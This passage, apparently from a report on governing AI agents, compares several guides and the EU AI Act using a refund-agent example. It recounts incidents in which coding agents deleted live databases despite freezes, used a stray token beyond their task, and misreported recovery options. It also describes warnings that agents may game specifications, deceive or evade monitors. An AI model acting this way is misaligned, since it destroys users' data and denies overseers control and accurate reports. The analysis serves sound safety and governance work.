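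To find out whether the language itself causes the gap, the developer can translate 200 English requests into Spanish and run both versions with a stub in place of the payment function. Suppose the agent approves only the English version in 18 pairs and only the Spanish version in 4. If language had no effect, the two kinds of disagreement should be about equally common, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 200 such tests. The traces may then show the cause, such as a policy search that works badly for Spanish questions because the policy is in English.

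Both tests take the refund policy as given. If the 30 days start at purchase, customers in remote areas have less time to return shoes than customers in cities. An agent that applies this rule correctly passes the parity test despite this disadvantage.

Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability is harder because companies often don't hold that information and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts its use. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias.

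### Testing words and testing decisions

Suppose the agent sends the same courteous message to the 24 customers it wrongly refused in Spanish: "I'm sorry, but this order does not qualify for a refund." The message would pass both a filter that checks each reply for offensive content and a neutrality test. Someone could detect the unequal treatment only by counting decisions across many runs.

A parity test should compare waiting times, requests for photos and handovers as well as approvals and refusals. In the design where a model only sorts requests into four reasons and code applies the policy, the model can't refuse anyone directly. But if it labels Spanish messages "other" more often, more of those customers have to wait for a person, even if their approval rate ends up the same as other customers'.

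IMDA lists biased or unfair actions among the main risks of agents, with vendor selection, grants and hiring as examples. It reasons that known biases in language models can carry over into actions, but its list includes no measured rates for agents in use. Its closest evidence from the field is the case study of the recruitment company X0PA, which trains its users to expect that agents may misread non-standard career paths and give less confident evaluations of candidates with little historical data. These weaknesses could disadvantage people who took time off to raise children, for example, but the case study doesn't report how often they occur or whom they affect. With so little evidence, a company has reason to measure its own agent's decisions rather than assume they are fair or biased.

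### Disclosure to people who never chose the agent

A customer who opens a chat has at least decided to contact the shop, but an agent may also email people who haven't, such as a courier's employee who can help with a late parcel. That employee has not accepted any terms of service or seen a disclaimer on the shop's website.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. A company that builds an agent for its own customer service counts as a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the rule to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or buy things. Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. If a provider can't predict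 whether its agent will deal with people directly, the agent should identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

The guidelines also describe disclosures that are insufficient on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a vague label such as "assistant"
- a general notice that "Services on this website use AI"
- a sound at the start of a phone call

One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Riskier settings may need reminders. The European Commission counts complaints handling as one of these settings, and that could well cover a refund dispute.

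Human involvement removes the duty only if a person acts as the customer's main contact and properly reviews and sends the agent's messages. A reviewer who approves a $90 payment without reading the agent's reply probably doesn't meet that test.

Telling the courier's employee that an AI agent is writing to them doesn't give them a way to refuse to deal with it. The company can offer one by including a telephone number or a human colleague's address in the agent's emails.

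### Accountability, appeals and data use in Singapore's framework

IMDA's accountability provisions cover who answers for an agent inside an organisation. Leaders set its permitted uses and limits, product teams build, test and monitor it, security teams set baseline protections, and employees who use it follow the rules and report problems. In a case study from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, a named owner remains accountable for the use of a report-drafting system, although a separate team builds and monitors it.

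Under the provisions on end users, customers should learn at the point of interaction that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide, how it uses their data and which person to contact if they are dissatisfied with a decision. Employees who use agents in their work should also get training, partly so that they keep the skills to do the job themselves if the agent fails.

The two sets of provisions leave gaps between them. IMDA wants dissatisfied customers to have a human contact, but it doesn't say that this person must reconsider the decision or be able to reverse it. Its sample list of internal duties includes setting up escalation processes, but not deciding customers' appeals. It also suggests asking users to double-check everything the agent tells them. A customer can check a purchase date against a receipt, but can't tell whether the agent used the right version of the policy.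 People an agent assesses without talking to them, such as job applicants it ranks, fit neither of IMDA's two types of user.

For the refund agent, a useful appeal would start with a reason the customer can dispute: "You bought the shoes on 20 June and asked for a refund on 29 July, 39 days later. The limit is 30 days." Code should take these facts from the order record, not from the model's explanation. A person who can approve the refund would then review the evidence. The company can also track how many refusals staff overturn in each language, although customers who appeal are not a random sample.

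A company may also take data that an agent collected for one purpose and later use it for another. A photo of damaged shoes could become training material, or a record of complaints could affect which customers receive discounts. Google's chart lists "privacy restrictions" only under misuse by developers or users. IMDA asks organisations to explain how agents collect, store and use data, and to obtain explicit consent where necessary. A company can enforce limits on use by storing the permitted purpose with each item and having the database reject requests for any other.

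### Which duties are law

CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes Singapore's framework as a best-practice guide. Google's recommendations are advice from a supplier. The EU AI Act is binding, but the Commission's guidelines on it are not, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the AI Act's dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, from August 2026 to December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation also delayed by four months the requirement that AI systems already on the market mark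 the content they generate.

| Practice | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | EU law since 2 August 2026 |
| Tell them whom the agent acts for | The Commission's non-binding reading of that law |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | EU law since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions | EU law since 2 August 2026 |
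| Meet the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | EU law from 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | EU law from 2 August 2028 |
| Run parity and neutrality tests | Google's advice |
| Give customers a human contact for disputed decisions | Singapore's advice |

An agent that decides on shoe refunds is unlikely to be high-risk, since shopping is not one of the high-risk fields. An agent that ranks job applicants generally would be. Companies that use high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people will have to tell those people. Other laws already apply. Discrimination law can cover unequal refunds, even though no law requires the parity test that would reveal them. The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, though refusing a $90 refund may not be significant enough.

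### Inferring a caller's frustration

Google Cloud gives the example of an agent that judges whether a caller is frustrated. Depending on what it analyses, such an agent may count as an emotion recognition system under the AI Act, which defines these as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count voice as a source of biometric data, but not typed text.

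An agent that detects frustration from a caller's tone is therefore probably covered. Using a different word for frustration wouldn't help, because the draft rejects relabelling an "angry emotion" as an "angry attitude", as Hogan Lovells notes. An agent that reads only a transcript is probably outside the definition, but transcribed speech is a less certain case because the draft's example is about the tone of a written article. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

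The Act allows companies to analyse customers' emotions in this way but generally classifies the systems as high-risk. A shop that does so must already tell callers about the analysis by the time it begins, even if it analyses recordings after the call. The additional duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

Under the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, as HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports from the Commission's guidelines. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban doesn't cover call-centre customers. If the refund agent hands an angry caller to a human colleague, the software therefore has to stop analysing the call or reliably exclude the colleague's voice.

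## What the guides leave unsettled about autonomous action

Most safeguards in the guides work before or during a run, while a person or another program can still step in. The guides give less help when an agent has already done harm, works alone for hours, directs other agents or pursues the wrong aim. The table compares four of the guides on five questions about such situations.

| Question | Google Cloud | Kartakis and colleagues | OpenAI | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
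|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can a company undo an action after a software rollback? | A database records actions, but there is no method for reversing them. | Rollback restores the software only. | A person oversees irreversible actions, but there is no method for reversing others. | Actions should be reversible after a task, but there is no method. |
| When must a long unattended run stop? | Loops built in code end after a set number of rounds. | No stopping rule, but advice on budgets and a switch for each tool | After a maximum number of turns or failed attempts | Rate limits interrupt long tasks, and agents stop when a case is uncertain. |
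| How does authority pass between agents? | Agents publish their login requirements. | Agents publish their login requirements and share a trace ID. | A handoff passes on control and the conversation. | Delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. |
| What if the model pursues the wrong aim without an attacker? | Clearer instructions and tests of the agent's steps | Tests and monitoring for unexpected behaviour | No specific advice | Tests for shortcuts and deception, and checks for changed goals |
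| Who answers for harm? | Terms of service and a use policy | Teams have separate duties, and a product owner approves releases. | No advice | Organisations should define legal accountability, but there is no model for dividing it between companies. |

### Undoing what an agent has done

Kartakis and colleagues call rollback a production "undo" button. It restores earlier code, prompts and settings, but it doesn't bring back money the agent has paid or data it has deleted. For that, a company needs compensating actions, which offset the effects of earlier ones.

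| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a refund that the bank has not yet received | Cancel the payment | The customer may already have a message promising the money. |
| Paid a refund | Ask the customer to repay it | Some customers will not. |
| Deleted an order | Restore it from a backup | Changes made since the backup are missing. |
| Sent one customer's address to another | None | The recipient has seen the address. |

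Suppose a faulty version wrongly approves 200 refunds of $90 each in a day, a total of $18,000, before staff roll it back. If 70 of the payments are still waiting to go to the bank, staff can cancel them. If 52 of the other 130 customers repay the money, the company still loses $7,020.

Undoing some tasks takes several compensating actions in the right order. To exchange a pair of shoes, for example, the agent might reserve the new pair, book a courier and charge the customer a $15 price difference. If the charge fails, ordinary code should cancel the courier and then release the shoes. Software engineers call a sequence like this, together with its compensating actions, a saga. Steps that can't be reversed should run only after everything else has succeeded.

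Developers have to write and test the compensating actions before deployment. These actions must be safe to retry, since releasing the same reserved pair twice would make the stock count wrong. They can also fail, for example if the courier has already set off, so some cases will still need a person.

OpenAI uses reversibility as one factor in a tool's risk rating, but developers can often change how reversible an action is. A delete function can hide a record and erase it 30 days later, and an email tool can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them. However, the company then keeps personal data longer, and customers wait longer for emails.

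### When a long run should stop

Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 had coded alone for nearly seven hours on a complex project. For long tasks like this, Kartakis and colleagues recommend background processing so the agent can keep responding to users, but they don't explain when a background job should end.

Suppose a company asks the refund agent to work through 2,000 old complaints overnight. A limit on turns would eventually stop the run but would control its cost poorly, because each model call rereads the growing record. With the token counts from the earlier refund example, doubling the calls from 200 to 400 raises input from about 10 million tokens to about 41 million. A budget of 5 million tokens would allow 137 calls. The company also needs a time limit, because a run waiting for a broken tool may use no tokens.

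Budgets and time limits don't prevent quick damage, because an agent can delete a database in seconds at almost no cost. The company therefore also has to limit what the agent can do during the run. It could, for example, give the agent access only to the listed complaints, let it pay at most 100 refunds and block it from deleting anything. The six agencies similarly advise developers to prevent agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones without permission.

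Like limits on turns, these limits need to cover the whole job, including any secondary tasks and sub-agents. The agencies warn that an agent may start such tasks and sub-agents without its operators seeing them.

A company can also make the agent stop by default. The overnight job could receive permission to handle 100 complaints at a time, and a separate program would renew that permission only if the results looked normal. If the agent usually approves 80% of requests, 95 approvals in a batch of 100 would be a good reason to pause, because chance alone would produce a result that high less than once in 10,000 batches. The high rate could still be correct, since old complaints may differ from new ones, but waiting until morning would do little harm.

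### Passing authority from one agent to another

Google promotes the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), now under the Linux Foundation, as a shared way for agents from different companies to work together. Kartakis and colleagues contrast it with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool call requests a specific operation, while an A2A request can set a goal and leave the steps to the other agent.

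Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent to deal with a lost parcel:

1. The courier's agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, web address and login requirements.
2. The refund agent reads the card, logs in and sends a task, such as "Settle the claim for this parcel".
3. The courier's agent chooses its own steps and carries them out with its own permissions.
4. It returns the result to the refund agent.

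The login shows which agent sent the request, but not what the customer or the shop authorised it to ask for. If the refund agent may pay up to $50 and the courier's agent up to $500, a request from the refund agent could lead the courier's agent to pay $500. This is the "confused deputy" problem again, but here the agents belong to different companies, and neither company can see all the permissions involved.

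A safe rule is that delegation can reduce authority but never increase it. If the customer is owed $90, the refund agent may approve $50 and the courier's agent may pay $500, the most that the courier's agent should pay is:

min($90, $50, $500) = $50

The same rule works for time limits, so the earliest expiry applies to everyone. To enforce it, the courier's agent needs a signed record of each grant, including its amount, purpose and expiry time. The six agencies come closest to this by prohibiting unapproved delegation without expiry timers and "recorded grant chains", but they do not explicitly say that each grant must stay within the limits of the one before it.

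The sample Agent Card in Google's *Prototype to Production* is for an agent that checks whether numbers are prime, so a bad request could do little harm. A bad request could do more harm in another example, where a repair shop's mechanic agent orders a part from an outside supplier's agent. Kartakis and colleagues don't show anyone approving the price, or how the supplier would know that the mechanic agent may spend the money. In a third example, a fraud agent gets data directly from a transaction agent in minutes instead of waiting hours for a human analyst, but this also removes a person who might have questioned the request.

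Handoffs between agents within one company have a similar problem. In OpenAI's example, a general agent without a refund tool can transfer a conversation to an order agent that has one. The transfer is normally one-way and gives the order agent control and the latest state of the conversation. If a customer's message has misled the general agent, the order agent receives the same message and can issue a refund.

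Google Cloud describes an alternative in which the first agent uses the second as a tool, stays in control and can check the result before continuing. That check comes too late if the second agent has already made a payment, so the payment system still has to check the customer's authority itself.

### A wrong aim without an attacker

Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well. When the score is an imperfect measure of what they want, training can reinforce behaviour that raises the score in unwanted ways. The six agencies call this specification gaming and give the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots because it has to maximise a system's uptime. A refund agent trained on customer ratings could learn to approve almost every request.

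Unclear instructions can have similar effects. Google Cloud warns that ambiguous or contradictory descriptions can lead an agent to pursue incorrect goals, and advises developers to write more precisely. Clearer wording should fix a misunderstanding, but it may not remove a tendency the model acquired in training. A developer can test which problem is present by rewriting the instructions in several clear ways. If the agent still approves undeserved refunds under every version, the wording is probably not the main cause.

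Kartakis and colleagues put "rogue actions" under the same heading as prompt injection and attribute them to malicious users. An input filter could stop some of those users, but when the model itself causes the problem, there is no malicious input to detect. Spending caps and narrow permissions still work, because they don't depend on why the agent made a request. Human approval also works if the reviewer notices the mistake.

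Deception would weaken some of these safeguards. The agencies say that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. An agent may also behave better during a test than in real use. The agencies therefore recommend:

- rewarding secure behaviour as well as good performance during training
- comparing what an agent says it will do with what it does
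- checking its current objectives against an approved list before it acts
- testing whether it can get around monitors and human approval

A company that uses a model through an API can carry out the last three, but depends on the model's developer for the first and for information about the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documented 30 leading agents from public information and correspondence with their developers, found that most developers shared little about safety or evaluations. A buyer may therefore have no way to compare two agents on this risk.

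The six agencies also warn that more sophisticated systems may develop abilities their designers did not anticipate. A company that switches to a more capable model should therefore repeat its own tests and keep the agent's permissions narrow, even if the older model never caused trouble.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose a shop licenses its refund agent from a software firm, which uses an AI laboratory's model. The agent wrongly pays out $18,000. The shop's contract limits the firm's liability to one year's fees, $12,000, and the laboratory's terms exclude liability for such losses. Even if the firm accepts all the blame, the shop loses $6,000 and the firm can't recover its $12,000 from the laboratory.

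The three companies could instead divide responsibility according to what each controls. The laboratory could be responsible for changing the model without notice, the software firm for missing checks in the refund function, and the shop for giving the agent the wrong policy or too much access. Their contracts would also need to specify which records each company keeps, for how long, and who may see them after an incident. Without the laboratory's record of model versions and the software firm's traces, the shop may be unable to prove whose mistake caused the loss.

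Some harm has no single cause. In one scenario from the six agencies, several agents plan, retrieve information and approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent has a limited role and the logs are in different places, so investigators struggle to identify which component or design choice was responsible. A contract can set a default for such cases, for example that the company operating the agents pays unless it can show that a supplier was at fault. This rule is simple to apply, but it favours suppliers, who hold much of the evidence.

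The agencies ask organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies. This helps inside a company, but an internal policy can't bind a supplier. Kartakis and colleagues also cover only internal duties, with a cloud team setting access controls, engineers building guardrails and a product owner approving releases. Singapore's framework divides internal duties in more detail, as the chapter on responsible AI described. Contracts can't settle everything either, because a shop's agreement with a supplier usually doesn't release it from its legal duties to customers.

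### Three incidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

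The freeze and the approval rule failed, apparently because nothing outside the model enforced them. Replit afterwards added the missing safeguard, a separation between the development and live databases. Both Google guides and the agencies recommend least privilege, under which a development agent would have had no permission to delete live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reversed database changes. None of the four guides explains how staff should find out what they can recover after an agent deletes something. Comparing the agent's reports with system logs, as the agencies advise, would have helped to confirm the deletion, but logs don't necessarily show whether a backup exists. Staff should therefore be able to follow a recovery plan without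 asking the agent.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, suffered a similar loss in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. After a problem with its login details, it found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also let the agent delete storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

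PocketOS's staging environment didn't stop the agent from reaching the live system, and its backups failed because Railway kept them in the same storage volume as the database. Two recommended safeguards were missing: a token limited to its purpose, and human approval before deleting critical data. No time or spending limit would have helped, since the deletion took nine seconds.

None of the four guides advises companies to keep backups where an agent's credentials can't delete them. This is standard IT practice, but it matters more with agents because they can find and use a forgotten token very quickly. PocketOS at first had to use a three-month-old backup. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies, as Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports.

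The third case is harder to assess because AWS disputes the cause. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. AWS called the event brief and blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI".

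These explanations are compatible, because a person made the access error and the agent chose the destructive action that the error allowed. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and those were broader than expected. The approval rule did not stop the change. The missing safeguard was a separate, narrower set of permissions for the agent.

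No guide offers a method for dividing responsibility between the two. Amazon made the agent, operated it and provided the affected service, so it had no outside supplier to blame. But it also sells Kiro, which gives it a commercial reason to call the cause human error. Fortune (2026) describes a similar dispute over a wider set of Amazon incidents. Internal documents seen by two news organisations originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and someone later removed that reference. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. An independent investigator with access to the logs would be more convincing than either the company or unnamed employees.

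In these three cases, the companies could restore the data or the service, but others may not be able to. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season after an agent received access to the production server.

The incidents are good evidence that particular safeguards can fail, but they leave it unclear how common such damage is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases without an attacker, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs. Dramatic deletions are also more likely to become public than small, repeated mistakes such as undeserved refunds.

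### The six agencies' five risk areas

The six agencies sort the dangers of agents into five areas and give advice in each that goes beyond the company guides:

| Risk area | What can go wrong | Where the agencies go further |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity. | It must prove its identity again before every privileged call. |
| Design and configuration | Developers connect unsafe components or leave old permissions in place. | Companies keep a register of trusted outside components. |
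| Behaviour | An agent takes harmful shortcuts, deceives people or follows an attacker. | Developers test for specification gaming and attempts to evade controls. |
| Structural | A failure spreads among connected agents and tools. | Tool descriptions use a standard format without persuasive language. |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who is responsible. | Organisations assign legal accountability and investigate the whole system. |

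The advice on tool descriptions addresses a weakness in how agents choose tools. Agents rely partly on the descriptions, and the agencies say that they choose persuasively described tools more often. An attacker could publish a harmful tool under a familiar name and describe it as "the fastest and most reliable refund service". A fixed list of approved tools gives stronger protection, because the agent can't choose the attacker's tool, however persuasive its description is.

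One incident can involve several of these areas. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had not been given for the task, the token had too many privileges, and the backups were in the wrong place. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

To deal with such combinations, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each action, and asks how each action could be unsafe. For a refund, there are four possibilities:

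- The system does not pay a refund that the customer is owed.
- It pays a refund that the customer is not owed.
- It pays too early, before the checks have finished, or too late.
- It stops too soon, for example after refunding one of two items.

The analyst then looks for ways each of these could happen even if every component works as designed. For example, the payment function may correctly carry out a request while the agent correctly follows an outdated policy. Testing each part separately could miss that combination.

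The agencies are also more cautious. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". But their guidance lists well over 100 recommendations without ranking them or estimating their cost. A small company could not adopt them all, and would have to work out for itself that limiting a token matters more than, say, giving each agent a trust score. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which leaves a company that wants to automate payments with little guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

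### In defence of the guides

The company guides are introductions, so it would be unfair to expect a contract template in any of them. OpenAI wrote its guide for teams building their first agent, and advises them to start small and add abilities over time. A team that follows this advice will rarely need to supervise an overnight run or negotiate permissions with another company's agent.

The defence is weaker for *Prototype to Production*. Kartakis and colleagues call it a "comprehensive technical guide" and spend about a quarter of it on agents that work together. They recommend delegation between agents, so they could reasonably have explained how to limit it.

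The guides also refer readers elsewhere for security advice. Google Cloud calls its chart of risks a starting point and strongly recommends Google's Secure AI Framework for more comprehensive standards. Kartakis and colleagues refer to the same framework and to a separate paper on secure agents. OpenAI tells developers to combine guardrails with standard software security, which would include protected backups and limited tokens, though its guide doesn't mention either. This approach is sensible for experienced engineers, but beginners, the main audience for two of the three company guides, are less likely to know which parts of general security they need.

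The assumption that early agents have narrow tasks is also limited reassurance, because an agent with a narrow task can still have broad access. The PocketOS agent had such access while doing a routine job in a test environment. Even a short introduction could include a warning about this and a sentence explaining that rolling back software does not reverse what an agent has already done.
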